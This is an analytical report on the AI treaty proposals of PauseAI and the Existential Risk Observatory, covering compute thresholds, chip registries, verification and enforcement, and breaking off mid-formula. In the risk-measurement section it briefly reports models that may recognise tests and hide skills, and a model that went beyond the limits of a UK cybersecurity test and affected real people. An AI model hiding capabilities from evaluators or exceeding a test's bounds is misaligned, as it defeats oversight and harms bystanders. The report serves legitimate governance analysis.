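# The AI treaty proposals of PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory: thresholds, registration, verification and enforcement

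## What do the two groups propose, and when would AI development have to stop?

PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, both groups of Dutch origin, want states to sign a treaty on the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI wants training of these systems to stop now and resume only when someone can guarantee that they are safe. The Observatory would let training continue under supervision and halt it once public testing bodies judge the risk unacceptable. Both groups worry most about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They think this could lead to human extinction.

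The Observatory's founders set it up in Amsterdam in May 2021 to reduce extinction risks by informing public debate, as they explained in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory*. PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start it, according to its *About Us*. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and it now has national chapters on several continents. Otto Barten, who directs the Observatory and launched its treaty proposal, also sits on PauseAI's global board.

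### Compute, and the case for a treaty

Both treaties identify powerful AI systems by their compute, the computing power used to train or run them. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) using a large body of data, and the size of the training run is the total number of FLOP this takes. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would take almost 800 years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure PauseAI uses, while ten thousand such chips would take about a month.

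The Observatory's treaty, set out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), regulates compute as a proxy for danger. The paper points out that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also easier to monitor than ideas or code, because it depends on physical chips from a handful of firms, which outsiders can detect and count.

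National law could use the same measure, and PauseAI urges individual countries, starting with the US, to pause immediately. But it doesn't expect them to keep up a pause alone for long. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* attributes this to the race to develop AI, in which a state that stops alone gives an economic and strategic advantage to those that continue. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, accept that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution. Scholefield and colleagues add that the harms would cross borders, and that no state can check compliance alone because the chip supply chain is global.

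### The PauseAI treaty

PauseAI publishes its treaty as a web page, the "PauseAI Proposal", and has rewritten it several times. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called on all UN member states to set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, and it would have to approve deployments, meaning the release of a model for use. On top of these approvals comes the ban. Nobody could train a general AI system "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model falls under the ban if it meets any one of these tests:

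- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers or regulators can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, stay outside the ban. PauseAI doesn't define what would count as a guarantee. It accepts that the ban might never end, because the alignment problem, that of making an AI system reliably do what people want, may have no solution. Nobody currently knows how to meet the condition for lifting the ban, so the proposal is closer to a prohibition than a pause. Even a provably safe system would need strong democratic control before anyone could build and deploy it.

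The limit of 10^12 parameters adds less to the compute limit than it seems to. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, a model reaches the compute limit of 10^25 FLOP at about 290 billion parameters, well below the parameter limit. A model could exceed the parameter limit and stay below the compute limit only if its developer used fewer than two tokens per parameter, or chose a design that uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. Such designs are now common, so the parameter limit has some effect. But Scholefield and colleagues report that other researchers who considered parameter counts preferred training compute, because the two are correlated and compute is easier to monitor.

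The third test was the vaguest, and PauseAI (2025) changed it in the version of 4 February 2025. An expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, replaced the comparison with GPT-4. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold hardly changed. The new test can be checked, but only after training, and the treaty requires a prediction beforehand. Leading models passed 86% long ago, and as methods improve, ever smaller models will pass it too, including many that nobody considers dangerous. In the same revision, PauseAI gave up hope of an ordinary summit treaty and called for a faster process that no single country could veto.

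By April 2026 the proposed agency had a name, the AI Safety Agency (AISA), and the treaty had a second safeguard. PauseAI (2026) would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system even when the system is safe, and object to the instructions or values its makers give it. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 post by the British chapter, explains that countries afraid of being excluded from the benefits of AI could use the veto to bargain for a share, and that democracies could use it against a government that plans to turn AI on its own people. The chapter does not say how large the coalition must be, which matters because a few states could block any release if the minimum were low, and the veto would protect almost nobody if it were high. It leaves detailed treaty drafting to organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),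 an American research group with its own draft treaty.

PauseAI also expects its own compute limit to become less effective. Training gets cheaper every year, and the group expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and advances in chips. These limits would intrude much further than the ban on giant training runs, which concerns a few companies, because restricting publication would affect ordinary computer science.

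### Who would need approval at 1 billion parameters?

The duty to seek approval for a training run is separate from the ban and starts far lower. In both the 2024 and the 2025 versions PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters as the line. Take a model of exactly that size, again with 20 words or word-pieces of data per parameter, so 2 × 10^10 in all:

6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 80,000 times less than 10^25. The single chip from the earlier example, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would finish the run in three and a half days. A doctoral student or a start-up with a rented machine can do this, but under the treaty either would need permission from an international agency.

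The size of this burden would depend on details that PauseAI leaves open. PauseAI gives the figure only as an example. Approval could be a form that the agency answers automatically, or a review that takes months, which would often keep a small developer from training at all. PauseAI exempts narrow systems from the ban but not from the duty to get approval, so on a literal reading a billion-parameter model for medical images would need approval too. PauseAI also doesn't specify whether a "new training run" includes fine-tuning, the cheap further training of a model that someone else has built, which small developers do far more often than they train from scratch.

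A low threshold would let the agency see techniques before anyone scales them up, and it allows for the falling costs that PauseAI predicts. But PauseAI argues that a treaty is enforceable because training needs scarce chips in large data centres. A run on one chip over a long weekend would be very hard to detect that way, so dishonest developers could probably skip the paperwork that honest ones would have to do.

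### The conditional treaty

Barten presented the milder alternative in Time on 15 November 2024. States would agree in advance to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to loss of control. He took the idea from the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended earlier that year, promises that take effect when a model shows some specified dangerous ability. The paper of March 2025 turned the idea into provisions, which work in this order:

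1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold. They also decide how to count the compute and when to revise the figure, and they may add other measures.
2. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must let an institute or another public body test it during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. The testers get deeper access than ordinary users, up to the parameters themselves.
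3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. They may demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a stated level.
4. If they find the risk unacceptable, states must make sure that development of the model pauses.

Developers above the threshold would also face audits of their information security, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. The audits would also cover governance, including whether staff take safety seriously, and accredited private firms could carry them out. Ideally the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones. It would also apply to any international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues differ on this point from several earlier proposals, which would reserve the most powerful models for a joint institution.

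The paper would commit states to different terms than the article. Barten's 2024 trigger would have stopped all potentially unsafe training in a country, while the 2025 trigger would stop only the model that failed. The paper also sets no compute threshold. Thresholds in the international proposals it reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand, so it is not yet clear which developers the conditional treaty would cover.

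Scholefield and colleagues also leave it unclear who bears the burden of proof. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer, but they tie the pause to a finding that the risk *is* unacceptable, which puts it on the institute. They do not say what happens to a model when the evidence settles neither question, which would currently be the usual case.

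### Can anyone measure the risk?

Barten proposed in Time that developers could go on building general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% (1 in 50,000) per year, which he called the threshold "we accept for nuclear reactors". The 2025 paper uses a different nuclear figure, the US regulator's goal of less than 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. Barten's limit is five times stricter, but the events are hardly comparable, since a reactor core can melt without killing anyone. He does not say whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. If fifty models each ran exactly at the limit, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 0.1% per year, or nearly 10% over a century.

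Engineers can estimate core damage because they know how often pumps and valves fail and have thousands of reactor-years of experience to check against. There are no comparable data for AI. Showing by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a yearly risk is below 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 model-years without a failure. The estimate would have to come from tests and arguments instead. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's results, that nobody can list every dangerous scenario in advance, and that the UK institute itself has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who notes that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless in practice.

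Evidence from 2026 weakens even the reassuring half of Righetti's point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested might hide a skill, so failing the test would be weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Anthropic also grades its claims in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which are far too imprecise to show whether a risk is above or below 1 in 50,000.

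Outside reviewers can judge only what a company shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because the safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. This was a fairly light review of the company's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but even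 with extensive private data it could say only that the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

So nobody can measure in 2026 whether the risk is below the 0.002% limit, and the limit's practical effect would depend on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that they are below it, none can, and all development above the compute threshold stops. The conditional treaty would then be very close to PauseAI's. If institutes must show danger, development continues until the evidence is stark, possibly too late for a pause to help. A middle option is for experts to judge the risk without putting a number on it, which seems to be the approach in the 2025 paper. Regulators make such judgements in other fields, but a state that dislikes one can easily dispute it.

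Testing also carries risks. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that a model went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test by the UK institute and affected real people and organisations.

Barten wrote in 2024 that all current AI was "far below loss of control level" and that the treaty would leave it unaffected. That assessment is now dated. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic itself warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. METR's "low" is still some way from an emergency, but it is a weaker assurance than "far below". The treaty's appeal was that it would not yet require any sacrifice, and it has lost part of that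 appeal.

### What a training threshold leaves out

A compute threshold avoids the problem of measuring danger, since anyone with the records can add up FLOP. But the total depends on which FLOP are counted. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data (pre-training), then improve it through further training, often by rewarding good answers (post-training). They can also let the finished model compute for longer on each question, which improves its answers without changing the model. If a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10^24 on post-training, the total is above PauseAI's limit, but pre-training alone is below it. PauseAI writes only of FLOP "used for training", and Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree over what to count.

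Careful drafting can solve half of this problem. Article II of MIRI's draft treaty counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (the training by reward just described) as part of a training run. PauseAI's British chapter already defers to MIRI on such matters, so it could borrow the definition. Compute used to run a model is harder to cover, because a model well under any training limit may become far more capable when its owner lets it work for longer or runs many copies together. PauseAI's capability test would cover such a model in principle, if someone could predict the gain before training. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes could count this compute or add another measure, but they would have to know about the gain first.

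Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute limit, but more slowly. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years developers could achieve with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP what takes 10^25 today, and the limit would be eight times too high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) think the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also relies on controlling compute, would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they warn that new development methods could undermine it.

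Someone therefore has to keep lowering the number. PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 versions don't explicitly give anyone that task, although the British chapter now describes AISA as the body that decides when more powerful systems are safe to develop. The conditional treaty gives the task to the institutes, and MIRI's *Summary* of its draft gives it to a technical body under the treaty. Other proposals would have states meet once a year in Geneva, or would revise the number every couple of months. Experts can move faster than diplomats, but letting them set the number would bind governments to limits they never negotiated, and each revision could bring new companies under the rules.

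### The institutes that would decide

The bodies that the conditional treaty relies on have changed since Barten proposed them. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US government turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments shifted the emphasis towards security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The US government also told its centre to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which fits awkwardly with the centre's role under the treaty of stopping American training runs. Barten listed China in Time among the countries with an institute, but four months later he and his co-authors wrote that it had no official one, only five institutions that together did similar work.

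Testing has continued despite these changes, but much of it depends on the companies' consent. PauseAI UK says that Google DeepMind did not give the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. The company did give it access to Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after more than 60 British politicians signed an open letter of protest. A treaty would have to replace this voluntary access with a legal right to test models and the power to stop development.

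The treaty would also have to settle who tests whose models. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to recognise its results. China, for example, would have to accept the American centre's findings on American models. Barten chose the institutes because, as public bodies, they are independent of the mostly private laboratories, but they are not independent of their governments, which have their own reasons to want the laboratories to win.

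## How would chips, data centres and training runs be registered and checked?

Enforcing a compute threshold requires finding the training runs that exceed it, including undeclared ones. PauseAI and the Observatory would both do this mainly by monitoring chips. Neither treaty contains a complete system for doing so, and the most detailed plan is in a separate paper that PauseAI's founder helped write.

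### What each treaty asks for

The PauseAI treaty lists several methods of verification: tracking GPUs (the processors that do most AI training), energy monitoring, financial intelligence, incentives for whistleblowers, chips that report on their own use, and inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. PauseAI doesn't specify who must report what, or to whom. Since developers would need approval for new training runs, the agency would have a record of the runs they declared, but the treaty has no register of chips or data centres. *Building the Pause Button*, a companion web page by PauseAI, comes closer to one by asking governments to list and contact every company and data centre that has AI chips. Officials would compile this list themselves, and the page doesn't say that owners must come forward.

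The conditional treaty puts more of the burden on sellers. Know-your-customer rules would require cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to identify clients who buy large amounts of it. Providers would also report, as far as they can, how much compute their customers use. Companies would report sales and purchases of AI hardware. States would search for undeclared data centres by remote monitoring, study customs and financial data, and carry out routine inspections as well as "challenge" inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating.

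Scholefield and colleagues would not require anyone to register a compute cluster (a group of chips that work together on one job) as such. Some companies, including Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres rather than through a cloud provider. The authority would know which chips these companies had bought but would get no regular report of what the chips were doing. MIRI's rival draft avoids this gap. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for data centres, and a coalition of states led by the US and China would then monitor how they use it.

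### One chip, from factory to data centre

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller scheme. The Pause Button paper, as we call it after its subtitle, came out of a volunteer research programme, and Meindertsma is a co-author. The scheme is easiest to understand by following a single chip through its life.

Registration would start with the equipment used to make chips. An international body would list the equipment that an advanced chip factory cannot do without, and suppliers would declare every transfer. The most important item is the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, so a secret factory would struggle to get one. PauseAI (2025) has asked the Dutch government to use this monopoly more aggressively by letting ASML supply only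 customers who accept independent verification and require it of their own business customers.

The factory registers with the international body and reports how many AI chips it makes, what they can do and who buys them. Each chip gets a cryptographic identifier, a code in its hardware or linked to its firmware (the built-in software that runs it). The code links the chip to an entry in a central registry that lists the chip's owner, location and declared use. Every later sale or move is recorded in the same entry, and customs officers check shipments against it at the border.

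If a cloud provider buys the chip, any customer who wants to rent more than a set amount of compute must prove its identity and document its project, and the provider logs the customer's usage. Certified auditors visit the data centre and compare the logs with the declarations. They might notice that the factory logged more chips than it reported, that a chip registered to one laboratory is sending data from another region, or that a project has used more computing hours than it should need. The scheme's strength is that a cheat would have to falsify several records kept by different parties.

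That strength depends on the parties being independent. If one government controls the factory, the customs office and the data centre, it can make all the records agree. PauseAI reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could already produce AI chips in 2024, although it was some years behind the leading factories. Chips that SMIC sells within China never cross a border. Inspectors would need access inside both China and the US to properly check chips that are made and sold domestically.

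Registration at the factory also misses the chips that companies already own. PauseAI's survey of existing data centres would be useful here and would probably have to come first. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention declarations of data centres only in passing. Once the authority had reliable chip locations, it could work out the size of a cluster by adding up the chips at one address, but until then it would have to ask the owners.

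### Which clusters would a register include?

The chip in the earlier example has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second but sustains 4 × 10^14 during training, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would reach PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and a cluster of 100,000 in about 3 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often use a peak capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second to decide which clusters deserve more scrutiny. The larger cluster has exactly that capacity, and the smaller one has a tenth of it. A register that covered only clusters of 10^20 or more would therefore omit the smaller cluster, even though it could carry out twelve forbidden training runs a year.

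To include every cluster that could reach 10^25 FLOP within a year, the register would have to start at about 800 chips, or a peak of 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second. This is 125 times lower than the figure in the paper, and it would cover many organisations that don't intend to train a leading model. Nobody has set a threshold for the conditional treaty, so its register might have to start even lower. The lowest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in other proposals is 10^21 FLOP. A single chip could reach that in 29 days, so a register based on that threshold would have to list individual chips.

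MIRI's threshold of 16 chips looks extreme by comparison, since a cluster that size would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The threshold makes more sense if many small clusters can work on the same model, because a register of large clusters would not cover them.

The records would also have to be accurate enough to reveal 800 missing chips. Factories make millions of high-performance chips a year. If they made 3 million, 800 would be less than 0.03% of the total, and broken chips and clerical errors could easily account for more than that. Inspectors would therefore have to choose between investigating many innocent discrepancies and tolerating gaps large enough for a forbidden run. Larger clusters would be easier to detect, because 100,000 chips are unlikely to go missing by accident.

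### Which methods are ready?

Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible way to verify compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections, and then checks built into the hardware. PauseAI's assessment is similar, but both groups rely on the same 2024 survey of verification methods by Akash Wasil and colleagues, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

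Customs and bank records can show that a company bought chips. Satellites and heat-sensing cameras can show that it built a data centre, and electricity use gives some idea of the size. But a cluster of 800 chips needs only about a megawatt, much like an ordinary factory, so these methods work far better for giant clusters than for those near the treaty threshold. If the host country agrees, an inspector inside the building can count the chips and read the logs. None of these methods directly measures how many FLOP went into a particular model. Staff would know about a large secret run, so whistleblowers could matter more than their place in PauseAI's long list of measures suggests.

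Hardware could measure the FLOP, but most of the technology needed is unfinished. Al Ramiah and colleagues collected estimates for five mechanisms, mostly from papers published in 2024.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Research needed | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Stop or slow a chip when it has used up a licensed number of FLOP | Up to a year | Low, if done in firmware |
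| Fixed sets | Limit how many chips can work together at high speed | Less than a year | Medium |
| Model locking | Encrypt a trained model so that its release requires a key | 1 to 5 years | High, with secure hardware |
| FlexHEGs | Seal each chip in a box with a second processor that supervises it | Several years | High |
| FLOP caps | Halt computation at a fixed total | Several years | High |

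Offline licensing comes closest to measuring how much computing a chip does. If a licence allowed 10^21 FLOP, the chip in the example would use it up in 29 days, and 10,000 licences would add up to PauseAI's limit. The authority could tell from the renewals how much computing each owner had done, even on chips with no internet connection, but not whether the owner had trained one large model or a thousand small ones.

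FlexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) could answer that question. During training, chips constantly pass partial results to one another. A supervising processor would attach a receipt to each result, recording how many FLOP had gone into it so far. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model, and in principle inspectors could check this total without seeing the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the design to be open, so that rival states can check it for hidden functions. The idea is promising, but a treaty signed now would have to work without it for years.

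Checking where a chip is is much simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. PauseAI says this method can be accurate to tens of kilometres. That is enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to identify the building it is in.

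In the US, the proposed Chip Security Act could make such location checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is weak evidence, but timing a reply seems within the company's abilities. In mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

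Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it would provide only part of what a treaty needs. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the government up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be location checks or merely "periodic" audits, which owners might anticipate. It also covers only chips that go abroad, so it would exempt the largest American data centres, which either treaty would most need to monitor.

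A second American measure took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control office, began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when only the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of these countries. Data centre operators can hardly comply without finding out who their customers are, so the rule works somewhat like the know-your-customer duty in the conditional treaty.

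However, BIS (2026) presents the rule as having a very different purpose, which is to stop foreign companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Tools built for this could later serve a treaty, which would save years of work. But China would have to trust a tracking system the US developed to keep chips away from it, and the US would have to accept the same tracking at home.

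### Training that is cheaper or spread over many sites

The main objection to these measures is that large, conspicuous training runs may be disappearing. The objection rests on two developments that affect a register quite differently.

Developers no longer need to put all their chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that cut the communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. It distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer links several data centres, from decentralised training, in which many participants contribute their own machines. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down, although Kryś and colleagues think export controls would remain useful. They also see benefits in such training, such as better privacy and less concentration of power.

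Spreading a run over many sites undermines remote sensing, any register of large clusters, and the "fixed sets" in the table. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede this last point and would use fixed sets only alongside methods that count total compute. But the run still needs roughly as many chips, so a register of individual chips could still work if someone adds up their use across sites. For example, a developer may have legitimate reasons to rent from three cloud companies and use 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above PauseAI's limit, but no single provider would see this unless the three reports were combined. The know-your-customer reports would have to go to one place, or at least one shared system, and identify which projects belong together. The conditional treaty mentions only "a designated authority" and does not specify whether this is one body for the world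 or one per country.

Falling costs are the harder problem, because they reduce the number of chips a run needs. PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If this continues and better algorithms also halve the necessary compute each year, as in the earlier example, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than $1 million after five years and about $6,000 after ten, a fall that few registers could keep up with.

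According to a more optimistic estimate on the same PauseAI page, non-state groups probably could not gather the resources to train human-level AI in secret until at least a decade after the big technology companies could. Under the assumptions above, a group with a million dollars would need to wait less than five years. A pause would presumably slow both trends, since companies would have less reason to invest in them, but nobody knows by how much.

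PauseAI proposes long-term limits on publishing algorithms and improving chips, to slow progress in both. The hardware limits would cover lithography and chip design, as well as newer technologies such as photonic chips, which compute with light. These limits are also meant to keep AI from advancing too suddenly for anyone to control when a pause ends. If chips kept improving during a ten-year pause, developers could use all of that progress at once afterwards.

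The hardware limits are the easier of the two to enforce, because so few companies can make advanced chips. But faster chips also benefit climate models, drug research and the narrow medical AI that PauseAI wants to protect, and a treaty could not easily slow one use without slowing the others.

The limits on publication seem harder to defend. PauseAI's example of a discovery that made AI much more powerful is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers presented it in 2017 as a better way to translate text. A censor would have had to recognise the danger in a paper on machine translation, and then keep it from everyone who could have used it harmlessly. In its 2026 version, PauseAI says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well in biosecurity. The comparison is only partly convincing, because few people need to know how to make a virus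 more dangerous, while almost everyone who trains a model wants to do it more cheaply.

A ban on publication would also not stop companies from making discoveries and keeping them secret. It could even hide progress from the experts who have to lower the compute threshold, unless developers had to inform them in confidence. PauseAI admits that these rules would be harder to enforce than rules on compute, because hardware is easier to trace than software. Scher and colleagues at MIRI go further and would prohibit the dangerous research itself, including research that makes their agreement harder to verify. This would cover secret discoveries in principle, but inspectors would then have to check what scientists are working on as well as what they publish.

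The conditional treaty sets neither kind of limit. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that verification may become harder as more people gain access to compute, and the treaty's institutes could respond by lowering the threshold. But if costs fell as fast as in the example, within ten years the institutes would have to supervise almost anyone with a good computer.

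## Who would enforce the treaties, and what if a state refused or cheated?

Good records can show that a state has broken a treaty, but other governments would have to make it stop. PauseAI and the Observatory explain far less about how governments would do this than about thresholds and chips.

### Which states would have to join?

PauseAI's 2024 proposal called for every UN member state to sign the treaty after their leaders had agreed on it at a summit. Few treaties are signed by every state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, has 191 members after more than half a century, and India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining. If a treaty can't take effect until every state signs, any state can also block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not taken effect because several of the 44 named countries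 that must ratify it have not done so.

PauseAI tried to avoid this in 2025 by calling for a faster, veto-proof process. It described the US and China as "crucial" but still wanted "buy-in from all countries". These demands are hard to combine, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. PauseAI may have in mind a treaty that takes effect once enough states have joined, with the rest following later. A small country then couldn't hold up the others, but the US and China would each keep an effective veto, since either could make the treaty pointless by staying out. Scholefield and colleagues think the conditional treaty, too, can work only if both countries join.

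MIRI has proposed two solutions. An earlier version of its draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and elected states hold the other ten. The November 2025 version starts with only the US and China, which must agree on everything, and lets other countries join later. Two states can negotiate faster than 193, but the others would be joining an agreement they had no part in writing.

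States could also start with a framework convention, an option Scholefield and colleagues discuss. They would agree on broad aims quickly and negotiate precise duties later, as they did on climate change. This might suit the conditional treaty, whose compute threshold is still undecided, but it suits PauseAI's proposal badly because training would continue while states negotiated the terms of the pause.

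### Who would order a halt, and who would carry it out?

The agency PauseAI proposes could refuse permission for training runs and deployments. This is more power than the IAEA, on which it is modeled, has over nuclear energy. The IAEA reports violations, but national regulators license the reactors. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that breaks the rules, but the US and China can each veto them. If a PauseAI treaty copied this arrangement, its two most important members could block any penalty against themselves. PauseAI doesn't explain what would happen if the agency refused permission and a developer went ahead with its government's support.

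The conditional treaty leaves the judgement to the AI safety institutes, while states "bear ultimate responsibility" for the pause. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states and the risk of conflict, but they don't give it the power to order a halt.

Suppose the American institute finds that an American company's model is too dangerous, and the White House disagrees. The US would have a duty to pause the model. But the institute is part of the US government, which could replace its director or ask for another review before the finding became official. If the British institute made the finding instead, the US could reply that its own testers had better access to the model and reached a different conclusion. The treaty has no voting rule for institutes that disagree, and no court or panel to settle the dispute.

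Military models would be harder still. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that public testers with security clearances handle the most sensitive evaluations. In practice a government would clear its own citizens. If they reported a bad result, it could overrule them and carry on, and other states would find out only if the government told them or someone leaked the result.

MIRI's 2025 version deals with this more directly. A training run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, so a foreign official could refuse it before it started. Both countries would have to let their main rival examine valuable code and data, which is a lot to ask. The unanimity rule creates a new problem because the council approves short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. On a literal reading of MIRI's summary, a suspected state could block an inspection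 of itself. The earlier version avoids this by requiring only a majority.

### What penalties do the proposals contain?

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the PauseAI treaty and the conditional treaty name no penalty for a state that breaks the rules. In a separate measure, PauseAI would hold companies liable for crimes that people commit with the models they develop.

The Pause Button paper is much more specific. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose penalties at several points in the chip supply chain:

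- Owners of chips could lose the compute licences that keep them running. Customs officers could seize undeclared chips.
- Cloud providers that fail to check their customers could face fines, then bans and criminal prosecution. As a precedent, the paper cites the $1.3 billion that US authorities fined TD Bank in 2024 for failing to do similar checks.
- Chipmakers that exceed their production quotas or falsify records could lose their manufacturing licences, their right to export and their public contracts.
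- Firms and countries that cheat could lose access to ASML's lithography machines and to the software that engineers use to design chips.

National authorities would impose most of these penalties. The body that keeps the chip registry "may not hold formal enforcement authority" over states, in the paper's words, and would instead warn national regulators and suppliers. This could work well against a company that hides a training run from its government. But a government that is itself cheating won't fine its own laboratory or seize its own chips, so other countries would have to cut off its supplies.

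Losing access to chips and the machines that make them would hurt some countries more than others. Most states can't make advanced chips and would soon notice the loss. China already faces restrictions on chips and lithography machines, so the threat of more restrictions gives it less reason to comply. The US designs most AI chips but depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. In theory, Taiwan and the Netherlands could put pressure on the US, but both rely on American military support.

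Cutting off supplies is also slow, because the state keeps the chips it already has. On the earlier figures, a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times PauseAI's limit, in 29 days. Refusing to renew compute licences would work much faster. With licences of the size in the earlier example, chips in constant use would stop within 29 days, even if their owner's government objected. But the firmware version of the licences is easy to tamper with, and the US and China would both have to let an outside body switch off their data centres.

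### Would self-interest be enough?

Barten argued in Time that the strongest states would enforce the treaty because, once they had signed, it would be in their interest to check one another and make sure that nobody else built uncontrollable AI.

This explains why states would inspect each other better than why they would obey. A government that is tempted to cheat might compare its gain, G, with two expected costs. It may get caught, with probability q, and suffer a penalty P. Or its secret project may escape control, with probability r, and cause a loss L. Cheating then looks worthwhile if

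G > qP + rL

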